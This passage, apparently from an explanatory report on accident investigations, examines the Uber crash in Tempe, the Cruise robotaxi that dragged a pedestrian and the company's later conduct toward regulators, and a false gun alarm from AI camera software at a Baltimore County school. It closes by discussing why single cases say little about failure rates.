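The NTSB also blamed Uber for relying on the operator without adequate safeguards. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. It had a camera facing the operator but rarely checked the recordings. People are poor at monitoring automatic systems and tend to get worse as the systems become more reliable. The NTSB said that weak state oversight also contributed to the crash, as did the woman's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by drugs.

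Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The company trained operators to watch for these pedestrians, relying on a person to handle a known weakness of the software.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. It also removed the braking delay. In a simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman from about 88 metres away and braked in time. This result is good evidence that the changes addressed the cause of the crash, but weaker evidence that they would work in other situations, because Uber made them after studying this crash.

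### The pedestrian under the Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the media.

According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the other car, one car length ahead in the next lane, hit her. The robotaxi detected that collision and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her too. Smart Cities Dive gives its speed at impact as 18.6 mph. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off again with the woman underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

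Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the errors that made the car drive on instead of making an emergency stop. The software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was. It treated the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic.

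Pulling over is usually sensible after a light side impact, because a stopped car can block an ambulance or cause another crash. People had already complained about Cruise's cars getting stranded and interfering with emergency vehicles. Those complaints may have made pulling over seem the safer default, but that is a guess. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is underneath or right beside the car.

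The guess about the type of collision became dangerous when the car started moving again. The software had tracked a person near the car until just before the impact and then lost her correct location, which was already evidence against moving. When a person disappears from view at the moment of a collision, the software should account for the possibility that she is under the car. Under the expected-cost rule, even a small chance of this would justify blocking the lane until someone had checked.

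Better recognition of the woman after the impact would have helped. So would a rule that the car must stay still after any possible contact with a person until someone has located that person. The rule would apply even if it was uncertain which part of the car made contact.

### What Cruise told regulators

Much of what happened to Cruise afterwards concerned its conduct. Cruise says California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff.

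The published investigation also concentrates on that conduct. Koopman (2024), in a paper based on the investigation, says that much of the 109-page main report is about who knew what and who said what to whom, and that the 86-page technical analysis is partly redacted. Outsiders therefore can't check Exponent's findings about the software against the full analysis.

Luu, who published notes on the main report, read five news stories about it and thought that the journalists who wrote four of them probably hadn't read the report. A short summary can easily obscure the order of events. A reader who hears only that a robotaxi hit and dragged a pedestrian may conclude that the car never detected her, and may not realize that the most clearly avoidable harm came after it had stopped.

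### The false gun alarm in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School, handcuffed him and searched him. They found an empty crisp packet. The school system uses software from the company Omnilert to search its security-camera pictures for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives these times:

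| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety managers and a county police employee review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local police station |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Only the reviewers were supposed to decide whether to involve the police. Other staff, including the principal, received the alerts for information. The principal opened a link in a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that enlarging the picture could cause someone to miss the later message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed that message only after speaking to the police.

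The software's guess led police to act at 7:17, eleven minutes after the trained reviewers had rejected it. Officers arrived expecting an armed person, when the only evidence was a doubtful picture. The police later called their response appropriate for the information they had received.

Past alerts also gave reason for doubt. The inspector general reported thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1 percent of which required a call to the police. Such a low share is expected when real guns are so rare. If the district's 9,500 cameras had produced 5,000 alerts in two years, each camera would have produced an alert only about once every four years, but the district would still have had about seven alerts a day.

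### Working as designed

Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun* reports that Omnilert said the picture closely resembled a gun. The company said its system had worked as designed because it passed the picture on for assessment, and school officials also said the software had worked as intended. This defence has some merit, because the software's job was to send doubtful pictures to people, and the reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes. But the district's system also included the text messages and the people who received them.

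The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same form. Sending alerts to the principal only after reviewers had confirmed them would probably have prevented this incident, but it would delay the principal's warning of a real gun by a minute or two. The school's police officer could also have called the security office before calling the police station. The district told investigators that it gave staff in-person training, but the inspector general couldn't confirm this because there were no attendance records.

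It isn't clear what the software reacted to. An Omnilert spokesman quoted in Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security* blamed the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way the student was holding it. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand, not the packet, had triggered the alert. Engineers could test these explanations by altering the picture one element at a time and running the software again on each version.

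The inspector general also found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software doesn't take a person's race into account. The software could still make more mistakes with some students than with others, since lighting and skin tone can affect a picture. To find out, researchers would need to compare false-alarm rates across many students. The student's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about a group of white students, which testing the software couldn't answer.

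### From one case to a rate

One well-documented case is enough to show how a failure can happen. After the Tempe crash, for example, other developers could check whether their own software discards an object's earlier positions when its label changes, even without knowing how often this had caused crashes.

The same case is nearly useless for estimating a rate. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles, and killed one person. That is more than 160 times the death rate Kalra and Paddock used for American drivers. But with a single death, the true rate could be from about one per 9,000 trips to one per 2 million. Even this range is misleading, because it is based only on the route where the death happened and excludes Uber's other test driving.

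A crash like this would have been hard to predict from Uber's earlier record. From September 2016 until just before the crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two, once a bent bollard and once a parked car.

People also usually learn of such cases because someone was hurt or frightened. If the woman in Tempe had crossed two seconds earlier, the software could have made the same errors without anyone investigating them. Most of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County attracted no public attention. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025) describes another false alarm there, in which police searched a school and found no weapon. This alarm may have received more attention because it came only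 weeks after the one at Kenwood.

A report that starts from a harmful outcome can also make the events before it seem more unusual than they were. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road, and no crash followed.
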